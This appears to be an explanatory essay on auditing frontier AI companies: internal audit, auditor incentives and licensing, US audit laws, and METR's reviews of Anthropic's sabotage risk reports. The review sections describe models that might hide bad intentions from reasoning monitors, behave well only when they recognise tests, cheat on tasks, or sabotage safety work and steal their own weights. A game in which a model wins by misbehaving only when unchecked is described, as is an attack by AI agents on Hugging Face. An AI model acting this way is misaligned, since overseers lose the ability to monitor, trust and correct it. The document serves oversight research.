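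They suggest more frequent audits of the fastest-changing areas, with automatic monitoring of things like access logs. After a surprise, the auditors could carry out a limited review in six to eight weeks, up to half the typical interval between major model releases. But each extra audit takes time the safety team could spend testing models.

The last choice is what the auditors may see. Policies and written procedures show what the company intends, while interviews and incident records show what its staff do. Auditors also need test results, logs and sometimes the model's weights to find out how the technology behaves. Being an employee makes access easier but doesn't guarantee it. Professional standards call for unrestricted access to whatever an audit requires, but Gomez and colleagues accept that even internal auditors may need to work in secure rooms or for limited periods. If auditors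 can't see the technical evidence, they should say so and offer only limited assurance.

### What protects an internal auditor

Schuett warns that managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, even those who are independent on the organisation chart. The profession's safeguards mostly deal with managers' formal powers.

If auditors report directly to the board, managers can't rewrite a report before the directors read it. In the novice experiment, the directors would learn that the safety team set its threshold after seeing the marks, even if the head of research didn't want them to. But the directors may be as eager to launch as the managers, or too weak to protect an auditor. Some of the OpenAI directors who fired Altman then lost their own seats.

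A manager who can't suppress a report might try to prevent the audit instead. If the auditors draw up their own plan and budget, and only the board can change them, a manager can't cancel the novice experiment or halve the audit team after an awkward finding. The auditors still need cooperation from the people they audit. The safety team can take weeks to answer a question, and the research division can say it has no computing power to spare for a repeat test. Schuett also expects companies in a hurry to release a model to press their auditors to rush.

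Protection from dismissal means that only the board can sack the head of internal audit, so the chief executive can't do so in response to bad news. That doesn't necessarily protect the junior auditors who read the transcripts. They may also hope for a better job elsewhere in the company, and if it pays them partly in shares, they gain from a successful launch. Gomez and colleagues say auditors' incentives shouldn't depend on developing or releasing models, which would probably mean paying them in cash. They also want a cooling-off period before former members of the safety team audit controls they helped design. That reduces the temptation to defend their own work, but keeps some of the best-qualified people away from the audits where they'd be most useful.

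In an outside quality review, people from another organisation re-read a sample of internal audit's files. An auditor who softened "five volunteers scored above 70" into "some variation" would know that a reviewer could compare the notes with the report. This counters the pressure to please colleagues, but the review may come long after the launch. If the company chooses and pays the reviewers, they also have a reason to soften their criticism. Reviewers may check only whether the auditors followed the procedure, not whether the conclusion was right.

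Even with all these protections, the auditors normally can't tell the public what they found. An insurer setting a premium would see the same published claim as before, and would have to guess whether anyone inside the company had objected to it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's position

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace –" a company's internal safety processes and governance. It reasons that internal teams know their systems deeply, while outsiders bring independent methods and specialist knowledge.

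The Frontier Model Forum's members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Outsiders would assess these companies, and the report draws on their practices, so it isn't a neutral source on how much outside scrutiny they need. But its claim that outsiders can't replace internal safety work is hard to dispute, because a visiting auditor can't watch the filters every night or decide whether to stop a training run.

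Whether internal work is good enough without outsiders is more contentious. The Forum would let developers choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. It also wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary. A company with something to hide could use either condition to keep it from assessors.

The Forum's own report contains a good argument for outside checks. It says that when assessors repeat a developer's tests, they often find subtle but important problems, such as mistakes in how the developer ran them or results that change with small differences in wording. It doesn't give a rate, but the admission is still some evidence because it comes from an organisation of developers.

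The Forum does not endorse internal audit in Schuett's sense either. The internal assessments it describes are mainly done by teams that test models and safeguards, and its report expressly leaves out wider AI auditing. A company could follow the Forum's advice and still have nobody to tell the board whether those teams do their job well.

### Which frontier companies have internal audit

Public evidence does not clearly show that any frontier developer has an internal audit function covering the safety of its models. Schuett concluded from public information from 2024 that none of them seemed to have an internal audit function, but cautioned that companies might have kept theirs private or called them something else. His finding is also two years old, so it can't establish what companies do now. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues used Monzo, a British bank, as their example of a company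 building up internal audit. Monzo went from an outsourced function to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

Some AI companies separate checking from development. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), internal experts who are independent of the model's developers decide whether to bring in outside evaluators, so a development team can't avoid outside scrutiny just because it is busy or nervous. But that decision is part of managing the risk, and an internal auditor would examine whether the experts made it well. Anthropic has had its internal stress-testing team review a risk report, which comes closer to an audit. Still, Schuett describes that team's job as showing how the company's safety methods could fail, which it can do without giving the board independent assurance about risk management as a whole.

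Internal audit is standard among large listed companies, so Microsoft and Google's parent company probably have people who audit their accounts and computer security. But those people don't necessarily examine tests for dangerous abilities or decisions to release a model. A company could clear this up without revealing any secrets by publishing its internal audit charter and stating who can dismiss the head of internal audit and whether the department covers frontier AI safety.

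## The case for public control over who pays and licenses auditors

Who can dismiss an outside auditor matters just as much. An audit firm that finds the five high scorers in the novice experiment has a reason to play them down if the company can replace it next year. An employee hoping for promotion has much the same reason. People who hold the third position therefore think the argument over inside and outside auditors partly overlooks this incentive. They want to take at least some control over the appointment, payment and licensing of auditors away from the company.

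Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the collapse of the energy company Enron in the early 2000s as a warning. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. This example supports separating auditing from consulting at least as much as it supports changing who pays for audits. Many AI evaluators are small, so they can easily become dependent on one company's contracts, and people who join them from AI companies usually can't sell their shares in their former employers straight away. Koivula and Tlaie add that research on financial audits has found that such incentives bias findings towards what managers want.

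### When it pays to soften a finding

Suppose the audit firm expects to earn $4 million from future work for the company and thinks a frank report has a 50% chance of losing it that work. A frank report would then cost the firm $2 million on average. If the firm softens the report, it has a 5% chance of getting caught and losing the rest of its business, worth $20 million. That is an average loss of $1 million, so a firm that cared only about money would soften the report.

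An auditor generally gains by softening a report when p × V > q × L, where p is the chance that a frank report loses the client and V is the value of that client's future work. q is the chance that someone exposes a softened report, and L is what the auditor would then lose.

In this example, either of two reforms would be enough to deter softening. If a regulator assigns the auditors, the company can't drop the firm, so p falls to nearly zero. Alternatively, the company could keep its choice of auditor while a regulator re-examines one report in four and takes away the licence of any firm it catches softening. Then q rises to about 25%, and softening costs the firm $5 million on average.

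Frontier AI is a harder case because there are so few companies to audit. Each client matters more to an auditor, and a young audit firm may have little other business to lose if it is caught colluding with one. The calculation also leaves out friendship and professional pride, which can matter as much as money.

### Five ways to appoint and pay auditors

| Arrangement | Who can dismiss the auditor | Who bears the cost | What can go wrong |
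|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee-pays | The audited company | The company | The auditor tries to keep its client happy |
| Pooled industry levy | The managers of the fund | All the companies that contribute | The industry captures the fund |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator | Usually the company, at a set fee | Officials are slow, choose badly or favour the industry |
| Insurer-paid inspection | The insurer | The company, through its premium | The inspector ignores harm the policy doesn't cover |
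| Public inspectorate | The government | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | Expertise is thin and ministers interfere |

Auditee-pays lets a company quickly hire an auditor who understands its systems, and nobody has to set up a new institution. Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to its risks and alternatives. They rule it out at AAL-3, the level at which auditors stop trusting most of what the company tells them. This suggests that they can tolerate it for the shorter audits possible now.

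An auditor may need more than money from the company it audits. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Even if the law controlled auditors' fees, a company could give such help generously to auditors it likes and slowly to others.

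Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier companies pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit that would choose and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On their 2025 figures, that would be roughly $10 to $50 million for each leading company, which they compare to what large listed American companies pay for financial audits. Each of these contributions would easily cover an AAL-3 audit, if Brundage and colleagues are right that one costs several million dollars a year. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

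Under this plan, no single company could punish an assessor, but the companies could together stop paying into the fund if they disliked its findings. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies the fund would assess, to recruit the founding members and provide the initial money. A government could reduce this danger by making the levy compulsory.

A regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each company and set the fee. The company would pay but couldn't choose or dismiss its auditor. The system would depend on the regulator, which might prefer auditors who cause no trouble. Auditors who get the same work however well they perform may also become lazy, so someone would have to check their reports. Because companies release major models every few months, the regulator would probably have to appoint auditors for several years at a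 time rather than for each model.

In a public inspectorate, government employees would inspect AI companies. They could have legal powers to enter a company and demand records, and the company couldn't dismiss them. But AI companies can pay specialists more than the government can, and ministers may pressure inspectors when a company matters to the economy or the armed forces. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and speed. Inspectors on a public salary can still have conflicts of interest, since they may hope to work for an AI company later.

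### Insurers and the German TÜV

The best-known model for insurer-paid inspection is the German TÜV, a group of inspection organisations whose work now extends to cars and medical devices. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several others. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association that both inspected and insured boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe this association as the beginning of the first TÜV.

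An inspector who also insures the boiler has a good reason to be strict, because passing a cracked one could mean paying for the explosion. A TÜV organisation that only charges the maker a fee for a certificate has no such stake, so its incentives are closer to those under auditee-pays. The history therefore supports combining inspection with insurance more clearly than it supports private certification in general. The TÜV's founders acted only after a disaster, but Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to copy the TÜV before their first one.

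Boilers were also easier to insure than AI. An exploding boiler damages one site, while Koivula and Tlaie concede that AI risks may be systemic and global. Suppose an insurer's policy pays out at most $500 million, and a model could cause $20 billion of damage. An inspection that cut the damage to $10 billion would save the public $10 billion, but the insurer would still have to pay the full $500 million.

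The insurer also faces little risk if courts don't hold the developer responsible for the damage. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want laws that clearly assign liability for harm from advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. They also say governments should require the frontier AI companies they buy from to have explicit cover for those risks.

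### Fathom's licensed verifiers

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, supports combining private auditing with public licensing. The government would decide how safe companies must be, then license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to judge whether companies meet that standard. The IVOs would choose their own methods and compete for clients. If one did its job badly, the government could take away its licence.

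Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that fixed rules don't work because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. An IVO can replace an outdated test without waiting for a legislature. Daniel King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards written into law.

Licensing makes it riskier for auditors to soften their findings, but they still have as much to lose by being frank if the company chooses and pays them. In the earlier formula, licensing raises q and L but doesn't change p or V. Brundage and colleagues want a similar check, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed American companies. The proposed body would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would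 approve the body's standards.

### What American lawmakers have chosen

In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits, and members of Congress introduced a federal bill. Lawmakers have been much more willing to regulate auditors than to change who hires them.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | Federal FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 2026; rules for IVOs due by January 2028 | Signed September 2026; registration compulsory from January 2029 | Signed July 2026; audits begin in January 2028 | Not passed |
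| Must a company have an audit? | No | No | Yes, every year | Yes, every year; the largest also need continuing assessment by an IVO |
| Who selects and pays the auditor? | The company | Whoever commissions the audit, normally the company | The company | The company |
| What becomes public? | The state's criteria for IVOs | Details of registered auditors | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report |
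| What follows a bad finding? | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic | Publication; possible action by the attorney general | A formal response to the regulator; possible suspension if catastrophe is imminent |

SB 813 turns Fathom's idea into a voluntary scheme. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source and describes an earlier version that would have created a special AI commission. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's existing Government Operations Agency designates the IVOs and can suspend them or end their designation. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result, and the IVO must reach its conclusions free of the company's control.

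IVOs must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding. The law doesn't require them to publish their findings about a particular company. If someone sues the company for harm, an audit that met the state's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive, so a company has some reason to volunteer for one. The agency must also convene working groups to help identify those standards. The groups will include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, which gives the industry some influence over how strictly IVOs judge it.

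AB 1405 covers more auditors but requires less of them. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who audits the AI controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law will have to register from January 2029. Auditors must describe their services and procedures, but registration doesn't mean that California endorses the auditor. They can't audit their own work or a company in which they have a compromising financial interest, though a reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such an interest.

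The legislature weakened the rule on auditors who go to work for the companies they audit. An earlier version barred them from taking a job at the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids them to seek, negotiate or accept one while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes for an offer can apply the day after finishing. The rule is stricter for people moving the other way. Anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months can't work on its audit.

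The auditor gives its report to the company and must say what it couldn't examine. AB 1405 doesn't make the company publish the report or correct the problems it describes. But anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants follow their profession's rules instead, and the state board of accountancy investigates complaints about them.

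Illinois is the only state to require an independent audit of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Each year, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and examines the internal controls it uses to comply. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. Both law firms say the auditor must be competent in frontier AI safety, but neither mentions a licence.

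The auditor's report must name any conflicts of interest among the people who did the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company also sends the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a person harmed by a model can't sue under it.

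The duty to publish makes it harder for a company to hide a finding than it is under either California law. But an Illinois auditor mainly checks compliance, so a company whose safety framework meets the legal requirements but is too lax could receive a clean report every year.

### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tries to close this gap with two audits. Companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and earned more than $50 million, would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Companies that have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which would judge whether their safety framework itself is good enough.

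A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its testing plan is adequate. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. This would make it harder for the company to negotiate milder wording before the regulator sees the findings.

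After a bad finding, the company would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it plans to respond, and the IVO would have seven days to say whether the plan is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to respond to the Under Secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A company that withheld records or failed to respond could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. The Under Secretary's regulations could require some of the recommended corrections, but the bill itself doesn't require the company to make every one.

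If the IVO concluded that a catastrophe might be imminent, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model or restrict its use, even inside the company. None of the state laws described here gives auditors such a direct way to alert someone who can stop a model.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Its original text would have overridden state laws on the same subject, including SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. On 19 November, Trahan released a new summary under which stronger state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the sponsors were still rewriting the bill and hadn't released the full text. Unless Congress passes it before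 the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers by then, but in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear what form the party's work on AI will take.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also calls for outside auditors, but has no legal force. Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026). SB 315, by contrast, will legally require the large developers it covers to hire an auditor from 2028. The accord might still lead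 to some audits before then.

### Would licensed verifiers compete on leniency?

If companies choose their own verifiers, the most lenient ones may get the most work. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers plenty of room to be lenient, because it treats a model as safe enough when its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two verifiers run the same tests and both estimate the expected harm at $60 billion. One values the benefits at $50 billion and the other at $80 billion. Only the second would pass the model, so the company would prefer to hire it.

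Supporters reply that verifiers would be held accountable for their mistakes. Under the bill, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. Fathom expects competition under these conditions to produce better methods. A careful IVO could also use the exception to protect itself by reporting every weakness it finds rather than softening its findings.

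This reply works better for failures that come to light quickly. If a lenient IVO had a 2% chance each year of being found out, it would have an 82% chance of keeping its licence for ten years. The bill would also protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A lenient IVO therefore wouldn't bear the losses that made the early boiler inspectors careful, though some protection is understandable, since few firms would take on work that could bankrupt them after one disaster.

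Regular checks on the verifiers would deter leniency better than waiting for a disaster. The bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, but it sets no minimum number of these assessments. If only three IVOs had licences, the Under Secretary might also hesitate to remove one, because its clients would have to find another quickly.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, objects that the profession doesn't exist yet. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the CCIA argues that there are no standard methods, credentialed auditors or agreed rules of evidence for the Illinois audits. Supporters can answer that lawmakers have allowed time to prepare. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, and the federal duty to retain an IVO would start at least a year after the first IVO with room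 for a client is licensed. Still, nobody can be sure that enough good auditors will be ready by then, and a regulator with a deadline to meet may license weak ones.

A government that lacks the experts to inspect AI companies may also struggle to judge their auditors. Licensing needs fewer experts than direct inspection, because officials would review a few testing plans instead of every model, and the FRONTIER Act provides for panels of outside specialists to advise them. But those specialists may well have worked for the companies or the IVOs, so they would need their own conflict-of-interest rules.

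A legislature could address leniency more directly by letting the regulator assign a licensed IVO to each company for a fixed term, at a set fee. An IVO could then write a frank report without losing its client. Companies would also find it harder to reward whichever IVO placed the highest value on their models' benefits.

Supporters of internal audit worry that outsiders know too little about the company, and assigning auditors wouldn't solve that problem. Koivula and Tlaie accept that long partnerships are efficient, but they want assessors to rotate so that none becomes dependent on the company. Rotation would make an auditor leave just as it had come to know the company well.

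## Whether companies' own safety reports hold up under outside review

The value of an outside auditor depends partly on how unreliable companies' own reports are. A report can contain false claims, include conclusions that its facts don't support, or leave out something important.

The self-report in the novice experiment gave correct averages, but it drew too strong a conclusion and left out the five volunteers who scored high. An auditor can check the averages against the marks, and any careful reader can question the conclusion. Only someone who knows that there are more results than the report shows can notice that the five volunteers are missing.

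The best evidence about real reports comes from Anthropic, because its own staff and METR, an outside non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the same documents. METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). Bowman works at Anthropic and is the first author of the earliest report.

### Three reviews of Anthropic's reports

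That report, published in October 2025, dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful acts that a model carries out on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might tamper with safety experiments or steal its own weights. Anthropic spent six months on the report and concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed Anthropic's second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in March 2026. In May, METR reviewed the section of a broader risk report where Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research.

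| | Pilot sabotage report | Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Section on automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
| Private material METR received | Unredacted report, draft internal review, samples of test data, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, survey questions, some results of internal monitoring |
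| Did METR agree with the conclusion? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only because of evidence from elsewhere |
| Main objection | The model might hide simple bad intentions | The model might behave well because it recognises tests | A staff survey was weak evidence |
| METR's view of the redactions | Justified | Justified, though Anthropic could publish part of one passage | None for METR to judge |

The internal reviewers belonged to Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Bowman says they fact-checked the whole pilot report and analysed many of the results themselves. They disagreed with some of its framing but accepted its conclusion. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) similarly write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that both reviews agreed with its assessment of the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. METR also received the internal reviews of the 2026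 reports but doesn't report their conclusions.

The agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be, because METR and the internal team both worked mostly from evidence that Anthropic had gathered. METR also saw a draft of the internal review soon after it started.

### Mistakes about the facts

The pilot led to an important correction. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI systems can read it for signs of bad intentions. But if a company penalises a model in training for writing down a bad intention, the model may learn to omit the intention from its reasoning without losing it. METR therefore asked Anthropic whether its training had put any such pressure on the written reasoning.

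According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The correction followed METR's question even though, by Bowman's account, the internal reviewers had access to all the same information.

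This counts in favour of outside review, but METR could only ask, and Anthropic's own staff had to find the answer. A company that wanted to hide the problem could have repeated its first reply. METR tried to guard against this by interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Those estimates mattered because Anthropic argued that Opus 4 wasn't a dramatic leap beyond its predecessors.

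METR found the second mistake on its second attempt. Most of Anthropic's tests of how well a model works on its own had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

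In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR objected that the follow-up might have pressed the five people to change their answers, but accepted that all of them had changed. During its next review, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. According to METR's summary of that review (2026), Anthropic had decided that this person was answering a different question and counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

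In March, METR had already criticised the survey and received answers to more than two dozen questions about the report, but it still repeated Anthropic's version of the result. One round of outside review can therefore miss a plain factual error, even in evidence the reviewers distrust.

At least one of Anthropic's errors probably made its model look more dangerous than it was. One of the company's tests measures whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this than earlier models, but later told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

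### Conclusions that go further than the evidence

METR objected to Anthropic's reasoning more often than to its facts. In the pilot, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. An earlier version of the side-task test supported this claim. Opus 4 never completed the side task undetected when a monitor could read its written reasoning, because it kept mentioning the task even when told not to. It succeeded in 26% of attempts when it could write private notes (Anthropic, 2025).

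METR mostly accepted this for complicated schemes but not for simple decisions. People don't need to write out a plan before telling a small lie, and a model may not need to either. A model might also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, without writing this down. That possibility weakens the evidence from every test in which a model behaves well.

Anthropic had published a result that fits this worry, from a simulated game that a model won if it misbehaved at least once but never while someone was checking. The checks fell on messages that looked like tests. Opus 4 won 75% of the longest games without writing out any reasoning, compared with 6% for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The test messages were easy to recognise, so the result doesn't show that Opus 4 could spot a realistic test, but Anthropic still called the improvement concerning.

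METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because Opus 4 had limited abilities and experience with earlier models was reassuring.

The objection had more force against the report on Opus 4.6. METR pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment hadn't caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which its predecessor did. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and checks for the two models. An assessment that missed minor misbehaviour might also miss something worse. METR was left uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from such an assessment.

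It still accepted the overall conclusion, but said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer writing in March could reasonably rely on that evidence, but it isn't available to anyone deciding whether to release a model, and it is weak evidence about harm that nobody would notice quickly.

By May, METR was relying even more on outside evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a problem with the staff survey besides its small size. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was one in a thousand. Even if every employee had chosen "unlikely", the result would have been compatible with a high risk.

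Anthropic also followed up only with employees whose answers implied a higher risk and didn't ask the other 11 if they wanted to reconsider, so the follow-up could hardly have made the model look more dangerous. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed people hard. The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers, since it included a table of questions about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

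Even a better survey would have left a gap in the argument. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. But if an AI system wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose what to study, research might become much faster without being fully automated, and METR thinks that this could be enough to be dangerous. METR also wanted an argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as work on biological weapons.

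METR concluded that the section didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. METR writes that it would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. It nevertheless agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model doing so.

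All three conclusions held up, partly because the models were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but the arguments for them were weaker than the conclusions suggest. Similar arguments would be much less reassuring for a model that might be capable enough. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing the wrong goals) from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

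### What Anthropic changed

An early version of METR's pilot review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. The published version listed nine minor issues and three significant ones, a few of which were new. Bowman and colleagues say the exercise also led Anthropic to substantially revise its list of threats and to change its training to make a model's written reasoning more honest and easier to monitor.

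Some of the benefit came simply from having to write the report. Bowman mentions a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, which turned out to matter for two or three of the report's nine sabotage scenarios. Supporters of internal audit could fairly cite this as a problem that the company's own staff found.

METR sent Anthropic a draft review of the Opus 4.6 report on 25 February 2026, and Anthropic returned a revised report six days later. The second version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, including the objection that Anthropic had looked for the origins of bad goals mainly in one stage of training. METR kept its two main objections, that the model might be recognising tests and that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. A company can fix a badly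 worded argument in six days, but answering these two objections would probably require new experiments.

The May review also has two versions. The original assesses Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April and finds a significant problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence. The updated version finds no such problem because it assesses the report as METR expected it to read after two corrections. Anthropic would make clear that one employee had never directly answered the survey question, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, as in the survey. Both versions find the evidence inadequate.

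In notices from March and May 2026, METR recommends reading the original reviews of both 2026 reports. This is good advice for anyone judging self-reports, since the revised texts already include an outsider's corrections. The updated May review also credits Anthropic with changes it hadn't yet made.

### Two correct scores for GPT-6 Astra

A company can also mislead people with a correct number. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve but that nearly every AI model failed when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

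The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the lower score came from its standard harness, which doesn't favour any company, and the higher one from a harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model sees. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning that the test has become too easy to measure further progress. The ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, and says it isn't claiming that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence.

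Both scores are correct. The lower one is better for comparing models from different companies, because it comes from the same set-up for each, while the higher one shows what Astra can do with OpenAI's own tools. A reader who sees only one score, without a description of the harness, can't tell which of these it measures.

A company advertising a model wants a high score, but a company arguing in a safety report that its model is too weak to be dangerous wants a low one, and could get it by testing the model with basic software. METR raised a version of this problem in the pilot. It thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long programming tasks with very expensive supporting software, which Anthropic hadn't tried. METR didn't think the difference made sabotage likely, but for more capable models, an auditor should ask what the model could do with the strongest available set-up.

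### What companies leave out or disclose late

Anthropic marked its redactions in both sabotage reports, so readers could at least see where text was missing. In the pilot report, it removed technical details, mostly about how it trains its models and filters their training data. METR thought publishing these details would mainly have helped competitors. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note saying it had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power.

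The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. Anthropic labeled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found the labels broadly accurate and thought that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. But METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published the other information it had shared privately. The section on automated research had no marked redactions, though it relied heavily on unpublished evidence.

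Anthropic has also published unfavorable findings about itself. In the pilot, it disclosed that one of its monitoring systems had caught only half of the attacks in a set of simulations. A company that cared only about appearances would probably have left this out.

In August 2026, Anthropic itself disclosed a more serious gap. The company uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

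The gap was still open when Anthropic wrote its February 2026 risk report. METR reviewed only the report's section on automated research and noted that it hadn't reviewed the sections on chemical and biological weapons. We can't know whether an outside reviewer would have found the gap. But a reader who heard that METR had reviewed the report could easily have assumed that someone had checked those sections too.

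Other companies omit whole subjects from their reports. The Chinese company DeepSeek published no safety test results when it released its V3.2 model, so readers can't tell whether it ran any safety tests. Anyone can download the model, so outsiders can at least test it themselves, and much more thoroughly than they could test a model kept on its maker's servers.

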